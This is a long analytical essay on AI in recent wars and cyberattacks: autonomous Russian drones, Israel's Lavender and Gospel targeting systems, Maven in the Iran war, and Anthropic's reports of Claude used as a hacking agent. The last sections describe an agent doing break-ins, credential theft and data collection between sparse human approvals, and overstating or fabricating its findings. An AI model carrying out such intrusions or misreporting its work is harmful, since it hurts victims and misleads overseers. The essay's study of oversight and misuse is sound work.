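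According to the account summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and on the last stretch software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the object to hit. In that account, the drone never reached the station because it failed to get round a nearby building. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that this was an apartment building, and that the drone struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

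Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) said it crossed "a dangerous threshold" by leaving machines to determine what counts as a legitimate target. That description seems too strong for this attack, because people had already decided that the petrol station was a target and that propane tanks were worth hitting. The software chose only which tank to hit within that one site. In the 2024 test, by contrast, the software reportedly had a whole area to search and could attack anyone in it.

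Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the deaths also involved the software mistaking one object for another. The drone hit a wall on its way to the kind of object it was trained to find, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working camera link might have steered around the building, or seen the people below and turned away. So the lack of a pilot matters here mainly because nobody could correct the flight, and less because software chose the tank.

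The drone stayed within its assigned task but failed to complete it, and no person approved the exact point of attack. Its single small warhead limited the harm it could do.

### What the recovered computer can prove

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest account of the investigators' clues. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside such drones, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

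The computer alone is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computer was its product, so the drones could process images on board. But a drone also needs such a computer to navigate by images of the ground or to follow a truck that a pilot has marked. Ukrainian military intelligence has reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot trace each one through resellers.

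The missing antenna is better evidence. Without one, the drone could not have sent video to a pilot or received commands, so no pilot chose the target during the flight. A drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no antenna either, but it normally carries a spool that investigators would be very unlikely to miss. Somebody could still have picked the exact point before launch, and the drone could have flown there using its stored images.

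The code makes that much less likely, because a drone flying to a fixed point has no use for a list of objects to attack. If the experts read the code correctly, it and the missing antenna are strong evidence that the designers meant the software to find the final target.

The code shows what the program can do, but it is weaker evidence of what one drone did on 6 July. Only a record of the flight, with the camera frames, the scores and the moment of lock-on, would show that, and the published accounts don't include one. The point of impact doesn't help because the drone hit a wall before it reached any tank. It may have already locked on to one, or it may still have been following its programmed route. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) relays the investigators' conclusion that the drones tested from May to July left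 the decision to strike entirely to the Jetson. "Entirely" is too strong, because people programmed the route and chose the petrol station.

Outsiders have also seen only part of the evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two wrecked drones with Nvidia modules inside, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The link between that drone and the readable code therefore depends on the word of Ukrainian officials, whose country is fighting the war. They could strengthen their case considerably by letting independent specialists examine the code.

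Still, Ukrainians were describing these drones before the deaths on 6 July. BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) reported on 1 July that an expert known as Flash had published photographs of a Molniya without a control antenna. Two days later, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) warned that such drones might evade conventional detectors and arrive with less warning. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first successful interceptions to late June. These reports don't show who chose the target on 6 July, but they make it hard to argue that officials invented the autonomous drones afterwards to explain the deaths.

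There is much less evidence for Kuzyakin's allegation in Russian state media that Hornets aim at civilian buses. To match even the incomplete Ukrainian case, Russia would need to identify a particular bus, recover the drone that hit it and show from its software that buses were among its targets. Even that would not show that the drone chose the bus itself if it still had a link to an operator, who might have made the choice. Without such evidence, or confirmation from somebody outside the war, the allegation remains an unverified claim by one side.

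### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

According to UNITED24 Media, the current rules of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibit fully autonomous operation, which Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine tried, and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. Small Wars Journal describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on any use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Ukraine can't be applying it that way, because its army widely uses terminal guidance, which is AI in the final stage. The rule makes sense only as a limit on who picks the target.

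The rule has little basis in law. UNITED24 Media also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* quotes Bondar telling GZERO Media that there was only a white paper from the digital ministry, without the force of law, and that one of its stated aims was to avoid limiting military AI. Officials could therefore probably relax the rule without asking parliament. They may already be interpreting it loosely. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine's forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

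Industry and people within government are pressing to change the rule. Tom's Hardware reported that other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that decision-makers were discussing more flexible rules with defence companies. According to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, Fedorov expects the next stage of the war to bring systems that attack independently and eventually "battles between autonomous drones".

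Supporters make three main arguments for letting drones choose their own targets. The most common is that such drones don't need a link to an operator, which can be jammed. But terminal guidance already solves much of that problem while leaving the choice of target to a person. The second is safety. Russia's Rubicon drone unit prioritizes killing drone pilots, and autonomous drones could let pilots launch from farther away, though longer-range drones with a satellite link offer some of the same protection. The third, manpower, is harder to answer. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Walrus told Euromaidan Press that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once. If a person has to examine each target, the number of people limits the number of attacks, and only software that selects targets removes that limit.

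Opponents cite the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. A classifier's score helps only a little in telling soldiers from civilians, because it cannot show who is in a vehicle, and it does not help weigh harm against gain. Small Wars Journal adds that responsibility becomes unclear when the developer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state can each blame another. The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose letting computers find and attack targets on their own, and one academic who spoke to New Scientist called the 2024 attack a theft of human dignity.

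Some of the resistance is purely practical, since both Ukrainians and Russians worry about drones attacking their own side. Another academic inferred from the 2024 test that keeping people in the loop must have proved more effective. That is a reasonable guess about why nobody repeated the test, but Kokhanovskyy's account doesn't establish it. Better software could remove the practical worries, but the legal objection about weighing harm would remain even if the classifier never misidentified a vehicle.

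Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. That may be true of many operators, but it is at least as good a reason to give them more time and better pictures as it is to remove them. Even a hurried operator who can see the target on a screen might notice that it is a school bus.

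The case for relaxing the rule is strongest where civilians are least likely to be in the way. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 drones that intercept attackers in the air, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that it needs a person only at the last step. A mistake there could still bring down a friendly aircraft or drop wreckage on a town. Searching a road for trucks is far riskier because civilian cars use it too, and an exception written for interceptors need not cover it. International law is unlikely to make that distinction for Ukraine soon. No binding treaty covers these weapons, and NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards from the draft under discussion.

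## Target-generation software in Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used software to search surveillance data and propose buildings and people to attack. A drone that selects its own target does so during the attack, when nobody can review the choice, but this target-generation software is used much earlier. It does not fire weapons, and an officer has to act on its proposals before anyone drops a bomb. On paper, this is firmer human approval than is possible with a drone that has no radio link. The dispute is over how meaningful that approval was in practice, especially in the first weeks of the war that followed the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza.

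Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of the software. All of them spoke anonymously.

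### What each program does

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In a September 2024 technical and legal analysis of the army's software, Human Rights Watch says the program's lists include military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are tower blocks, banks, universities and similar buildings, which the army reportedly attacks to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Little is known about how the program picks them.

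Lavender reportedly gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A classifier normally learns from labelled examples of both groups it has to tell apart, but the army had labels only for people it already believed to be militants. Human Rights Watch therefore thinks Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method designed for this situation. The program looks for features that are more common among the labelled people than in the rest of the population, then scores everyone by how closely their data match those features.

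In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak lists phone locations, communications, payments, video surveillance and family ties among the data the software uses. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes features that such a "target machine" could treat as suspicious, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Bombing also forces many civilians to change phones or addresses. Since nobody has confirmed who in the unlabelled population is a civilian, the training data can't show how often the program mistakes civilians for militants. Finding that out requires someone to check its results by hand.

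"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does this, but did not confirm any other technical details. The organization does not class any of the three programs as an autonomous weapon, because a person decides separately on each attack.

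### Fifty targets a year, a hundred a day

The best-known figure for the software's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former army chief of staff. In a 2023 interview, he said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI "machine" produced 100 new ones a day in the 2021 war. The implied 730-fold increase is misleading, because other figures that +972 Magazine collected show that the army attacked at least 5,266 targets in the 51-day war of 2014. At 50 a year, it would have needed more than a century to collect that many. Kochavi was probably describing a slow period or one kind of target.

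The rate of attack is a better guide. Israel struck about 155 targets a day in the war of 2008–09, 188 in 2012, somewhat over 100 in 2014 and 136 in 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, it struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, which is two to four times the earlier rates. The army kept this up without running out of targets. Intelligence sources said that 100 to 200 strikes a day had used up every target of military value within three weeks in 2014 and within ten days in 2021.

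Software explains only part of this. The army had also widened its definition of a target to include the homes of junior militants, which produces more targets even if people compile the list by hand. Of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were power targets.

### One name, from data to strike

Before the war, officers who wanted to kill a militant at home first had to do what they called incrimination. They cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his address and established when he was there. They could manage this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target regardless of rank, which meant tens of thousands of men, many of whom it had never tracked. The table shows the steps for one of these men, as the officers described them.

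| Stage | What the software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learned the features of known militants | Whom to use as examples of militants |
| Scoring | Gave the man a score from 1 to 100 | How high a score made someone a target |
| Checking | Put his name on the list | Whether he was male, in about 20 seconds |
| Tracking | Followed his phone | Whether to add him to the tracking system, often along with many others |
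| Locating | Signalled that he seemed to be at home | Whether to mark the house for bombing |
| Strike | Estimated how many civilians were in the house | How many civilian deaths to allow, which bomb to use and whether to go ahead |

People were involved at every stage, but most of their decisions covered thousands of men at once. Commanders set the threshold, the permitted number of civilian deaths and the type of bomb for whole categories of target. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The only decisions specific to this man were whether he was male and whether the estimated number of people who would die with him was within the limit.

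Mistakes could also occur late in the process. Phone data can show that a phone is in a house, but not who has it. Sometimes officers did not check in real time and bombed a house after the target had left. The count of civilians could also be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by accident on its evacuation website, with population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the army used the figures, but if officers relied on them to estimate how many people were in a building, they could badly undercount the people in a block where displaced families had taken shelter.

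### What 90% accuracy means

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names, so a 10% error rate would mean roughly 3,700 people were wrongly listed. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

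A bigger doubt is what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so people affiliated with Hamas included police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of a militant, they would have counted Lavender as correct when it marked an emergency worker.

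The 90% measures precision, the share of listed people who belong on the list. It is easily confused with the false-alarm rate, the share of civilians whom the program wrongly flags. When most of the people scored are civilians, as with drones over a road used mostly by civilians, even a very low false-alarm rate can fill a list with the wrong people. Suppose the program scores a million people, including 30,000 militants, and flags 80% of the militants (all assumed figures).

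| False-alarm rate | Militants flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 24,000 | 2,619 | 90% |
| 1% | 24,000 | 9,700 | 71% |

A program that correctly clears 99% of civilians would therefore still be wrong about nearly three of every ten people it lists.

Precision also depends on the threshold for flagging someone as a militant. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like militants than those already flagged. In the same invented population, suppose a lower threshold raises the share of militants flagged from 80% to 90% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.27% to 1%. This would add 3,000 militants and 7,081 civilians, so about 70% of the people added would be civilians. Officers could not detect these extra errors from a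 sample they had checked at the old threshold.

The longest list may have been less than 90% correct. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) cites American and Israeli estimates from before the war that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. Even if all 30,000 were on the list of 37,000 names, they would make up only 81% of it. Islamic Jihad's fighters would raise that share, and the estimates may have been too low. But B. said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers.

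The list held 3,700 potential targets, and the army attacked only some of them, so the figure is not a death toll. B. spoke of killing "thousands", but nobody has published a count of strikes that began with a Lavender score.

### Twenty seconds per name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. At that speed, the whole list would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 people a single eight-hour day. At twenty minutes per name, it would take about 12,300 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under two weeks. The army's target-production division has hundreds of officers and soldiers. Twenty minutes may not be enough to incriminate someone properly, and the list kept changing, but the army could have checked each name for much longer than 20 seconds without halting the war effort. Another officer, who defended the practice, said that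 with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a program's output too much, even when other information contradicts it. B.'s account fits that description. Officers at first checked the machine's output for errors, but once they saw that it was usually right, they checked only that the target was a man. A reviewer who agrees with the software nine times out of ten gets little practice at spotting its mistakes, and may never learn that a man who was killed was a civilian.

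But bias is only part of the explanation, because the officers also said that the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, without requiring them to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. Warning reviewers about bias would not have helped much under those instructions. The check on a target's sex also could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man.

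B. nevertheless preferred the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grieving and angry officers may well choose targets badly. But to support it, the army would have to compare Lavender's error rate with that of officers using the old incrimination process, and it has published no such comparison.

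### The army's reply

The Israeli army rejects much of this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on the operatives of terrorist organisations, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said information systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own additional restrictions.

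The army also said that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, rather than by category. It said it does not strike when it expects excessive harm, which commanders judge from what they know before the strike, not from the results. It said it considers nearby civilians and infrastructure when choosing munitions, and that a clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. It described unguided bombs as standard in developed armies and said its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and that Hamas systematically places fighters and weapons among civilians and uses civilians as human shields.

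Israeli army spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the use of Lavender on 7 April 2024 (UPI, 2024). In a separate statement to +972 Magazine, the army called its software "auxiliary tools" that help officers incriminate targets.

### Weighing the two accounts

Much of the reply concerns what the army's directives require, whereas the officers were describing what they did, so both can be accurate. A directive may require an independent examination, and an officer under pressure to produce more targets may record listening to a voice for 20 seconds as that examination.

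The army's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified only as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and had used the program in the 2021 war to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. Human Rights Watch, which studied a presentation by the head of the centre, believes it described either Lavender or something built on the same technology. This evidence does not depend on anonymous witnesses. The colonel also stressed that people make the final decisions, which supports the army on that point. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the legal blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools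 to produce targets on a large scale.

The evidence for how little the officers checked is much narrower. The Guardian's report used the same six officers as +972 Magazine, so it does not independently confirm their account. Human Rights Watch relied partly on press reports and could not document when or where the army had used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. The officers' account is more credible because they gave specific details that reflect badly on themselves. B., who described the 20-second check most fully, also defended the software, so he had no obvious reason to make its use sound careless.

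The officers' accounts leave the timing unclear. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, until the army began to worry about wasting bombs. Others said that the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both are right, much of that bombing came before the approval. Another source said that everyone marked by Lavender went into the tracking systems only after ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers' description of the process is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many people died because of it.

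The army could settle much of the dispute with its own records of how many names analysts rejected. A rejection rate of about one in ten would support its claim that analysts examined the names independently, while a rate near zero would mean the officers were close to the truth when they described themselves as a stamp of approval.

### Harm from the software and harm from the rules

Even a list with no errors would have led to many civilian deaths under the rules the officers described. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Officers preferred to attack these militants at home, usually at night, and used unguided bombs that brought down the whole house because guided ones were expensive and scarce. Commanders made these choices after they had the names.

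Suppose, for illustration, that the army carries out 1,000 strikes on houses, each killing the listed man and ten civilian bystanders, and that 100 of the men are wrongly listed. The strikes kill 10,100 civilians, made up of 10,000 bystanders and the 100 wrongly listed men. Strikes on the wrongly listed men account for 1,100 of those deaths, or about 11%, which is the most that better identification could prevent. The other 9,000 civilians die in strikes on men whom the software identified correctly. A rule against bombing men at home with their families would prevent nearly all of the civilian deaths.

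B.'s account supports this reasoning. He said that after the first week the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because a whole family at home would exceed it. The software could still list and locate the same men. Commanders then raised the limit again. A general who helped to lead the American campaign against Islamic State said that its limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army can't set one acceptable number for a whole category of targets.

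The rules and the software also depended on each other. Officers could not have found tens of thousands of junior militants at home by the old method, so a policy of bombing them there would have had little effect without programs to list and track them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this argument furthest. He recounts that two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu reportedly answered, and told the army to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel argues that AI gave leaders the means to act on their intent and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions.

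He is persuasive about the bombing of junior militants' homes, but less so about the whole war. Netanyahu's answer suggests that the government might have bombed heavily with or without a list. Some of the deadliest strikes targeted commanders whom Israel already knew by name and could identify without a score from 1 to 100. A source said that the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in a strike on one of them, Ayman Nofal, on 17 October 2023. On this evidence, the software mainly increased the number of possible strikes, and commanders' rules largely determined how many civilians each strike killed.

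### New testimony and new figures

Later disclosures have added witnesses but few technical details. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival for *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), the film's witnesses include 24 intelligence personnel, four times as many as in the Lavender investigation. However, Abraham again helped gather the testimony, and some of the witnesses may be the same. Akram-Boshar reported in *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA* (2026) that Netanyahu had ordered the investigation and prosecution of soldiers who took part. A prosecution for revealing secrets would suggest that the soldiers had access to them, but not that everything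 they said is accurate.

Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film treats a partial view of the targeting process as the whole. He argues that commanders made the decisions, with intelligence and estimates of civilian deaths as inputs. According to Yiğit (2026), in *İsrailli askerler, ordunun Gazze'deki saldırılarını "sivil kayıpları" bilerek yaptığını anlattı*, a soldier told the French newspaper Le Monde that the army expected 300 casualties from its strike on a Hamas commander in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 and went ahead. The attack killed more than 120 people, most of them children. If the soldier's account is right, the estimate was only an input, as Grobman argues, and the commanders who accepted it are responsible.

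In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had also developed a more general tool, a large language model trained on Palestinian text and audio. Noon Post says analysts could ask it, for example, who in the Hebron area had spoken angrily about the army the previous week. It warns that soldiers could arrest or kill people for what they say, but this is a fear about possible use, not evidence that the army has used the model to choose bombing targets.

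By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, about 3% of the prewar population. Israeli military officials, who had long disputed the ministry's figures, reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 in January. United Nations satellite analysis found that the war had damaged or destroyed about 78% of Gaza's buildings by July 2025. These figures show mass death and destruction, but they don't separate strikes that began with software from other strikes, and many of the deaths had no connection to Lavender.

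Legal research has turned from single mistakes to the system as a whole. Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. The known error rate gives good reason to take that argument seriously. Every way of choosing targets produces mistakes, and the law does not demand certainty. But if the officers are right, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and still dropped the checks that might have caught some of those errors.

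### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States has been developing its own targeting software since before the Gaza war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, traces the early use of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that American forces introduced in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers, according to the survivor, who lost an arm. The military rejected his claim. Shabibi found no evidence from Somalia that the software reduced civilian harm, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, so a rise in harm after its introduction does not show that the software caused it.

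The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 used this technology on a much larger scale. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. They averaged about 340 a day, somewhat below Israel's daily rate in the first five weeks in Gaza. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's language model Claude added a "reasoning layer" to it, so part of the system was far more general than Lavender. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

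On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the software's part in the strike remains uncertain. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to confirm that a target was legitimate. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies what armies already do. He thought the greatest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

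By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In Gaza, officers could add names by lowering a threshold, which may be one reason the list there seemed endless. A list of bases, launchers and factories is harder to extend that way.

The use of such software has spread within and between armies. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 American military personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to the Washington Institute, US forces reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and they have announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. Israel has also used Lavender to search for targets in Lebanon, according to netzpolitik.org.

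## The AI-run espionage campaign reported in November 2025

In an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people picked the targets and software did most of the work of breaking in, whereas in Gaza software had proposed targets and people had carried out the strikes. The attackers connected Anthropic's language model, Claude, to software tools and used it as an agent. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the campaign is an awkward test of a claim about narrow systems, but Anthropic's account is unusually detailed about how the attackers divided the work between themselves and Claude.

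### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent scanned for vulnerable systems, helped during break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to ask for. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

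In November, Anthropic used this case as its example of hacking that people still direct, writing that humans had remained "very much in the loop". In August, however, it had written that the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

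These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Most likely, one person worked alongside the agent throughout and gave it instructions, while the agent often chose how to carry them out. Anthropic made the case sound more autonomous when it first reported it than when it later used it as a comparison, so its labels deserve less weight than the details it gives.

### Six phases and the decisions between them

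Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks and other financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

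The group had built a framework of ordinary code that passed jobs to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. The table shows how the work was divided.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Whether the findings justified going further |
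| Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, tested them and wrote up the results | Whether to exploit a flaw |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take in the end |
| Documentation | Kept records of the whole operation | What to do next with the access |

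Human approval covered less than the table suggests. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agent confirmed that the flaw worked before a person approved exploiting it. In its example of a data theft, the agent downloaded the results and created a way to get back in before anyone reviewed what it had taken, so the person giving final approval may mostly have been choosing which stolen data to keep. It is also unclear when using credentials required human approval. In one passage, people authorise their use for moving through a network, while in another, people only review the credentials and approve access to particularly sensitive systems.

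People therefore approved phases rather than individual steps, and the agent acted alone between approvals, so there was no human in the loop in the strict sense. In a shorter web summary with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It seems to use "campaign" here to mean the work against a single target. If so, people made at most 180 such decisions across 30 targets, and probably far fewer, because most attempts failed. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

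### Ten minutes of review for hours of work

According to Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours in the break-in example and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the data theft example, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the agent works for *a* minutes and the operator for *h*, the operator's share of the total time is *h*/(*a* + *h*).

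| Example | Smallest human share | Largest human share |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 2/242 = 0.8% | 10/70 = 14.3% |
| Data theft | 5/365 = 1.4% | 20/140 = 14.3% |

These extremes pair the quickest review with the longest run, and the slowest review with the shortest run. If longer runs need longer reviews, the human share is about 3 to 5%.

That is well below the 10 to 20% of the campaign's total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. One reason may be that the examples leave out the choice of targets. Neither figure appears to include the work of building the framework, which Klein describes in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* as the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human labour. Some of the AI's apparent independence came from programmers who had decided the order of the steps in advance.

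It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic's full report applies the figure to "tactical operations", while its website applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, told Congress in December 2025 that the group automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The "tactical operations" version is the easiest to defend because it is the narrowest and excludes strategy.

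Whatever the operator's exact share of the time, it is a poor measure of control. Suppose the agent spends four hours preparing to break into each of 30 networks, and an operator then takes two minutes to approve or refuse each attempt. If the operator refuses, the agent's preparation produces a document but no intrusion. The operator has contributed one hour out of 121, or 0.8% of the time, but has decided which of the 30 organisations the group will try to break into.

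The operators' control was still limited, because they chose from the agent's findings and recommendations, and a weakness it missed never came up for approval. They took two to ten minutes, six to thirty times as long as the Israeli officers who reportedly gave each name from Lavender about 20 seconds. They also had a selfish reason to look carefully, since acting on a false finding would waste their effort and might expose them.

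That reason has nothing to do with the victims. A drone operator may call off an attack because a bus has driven into view, but a spy who reviews a planned intrusion wants it to succeed. Human approval in this campaign determined where the harm fell and may have kept the group from being careless, but it was never likely to prevent the harm.

### Invented findings and ordinary tools

Anthropic found that the agent often overstated its results and sometimes fabricated them. The agent reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every claimed finding, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

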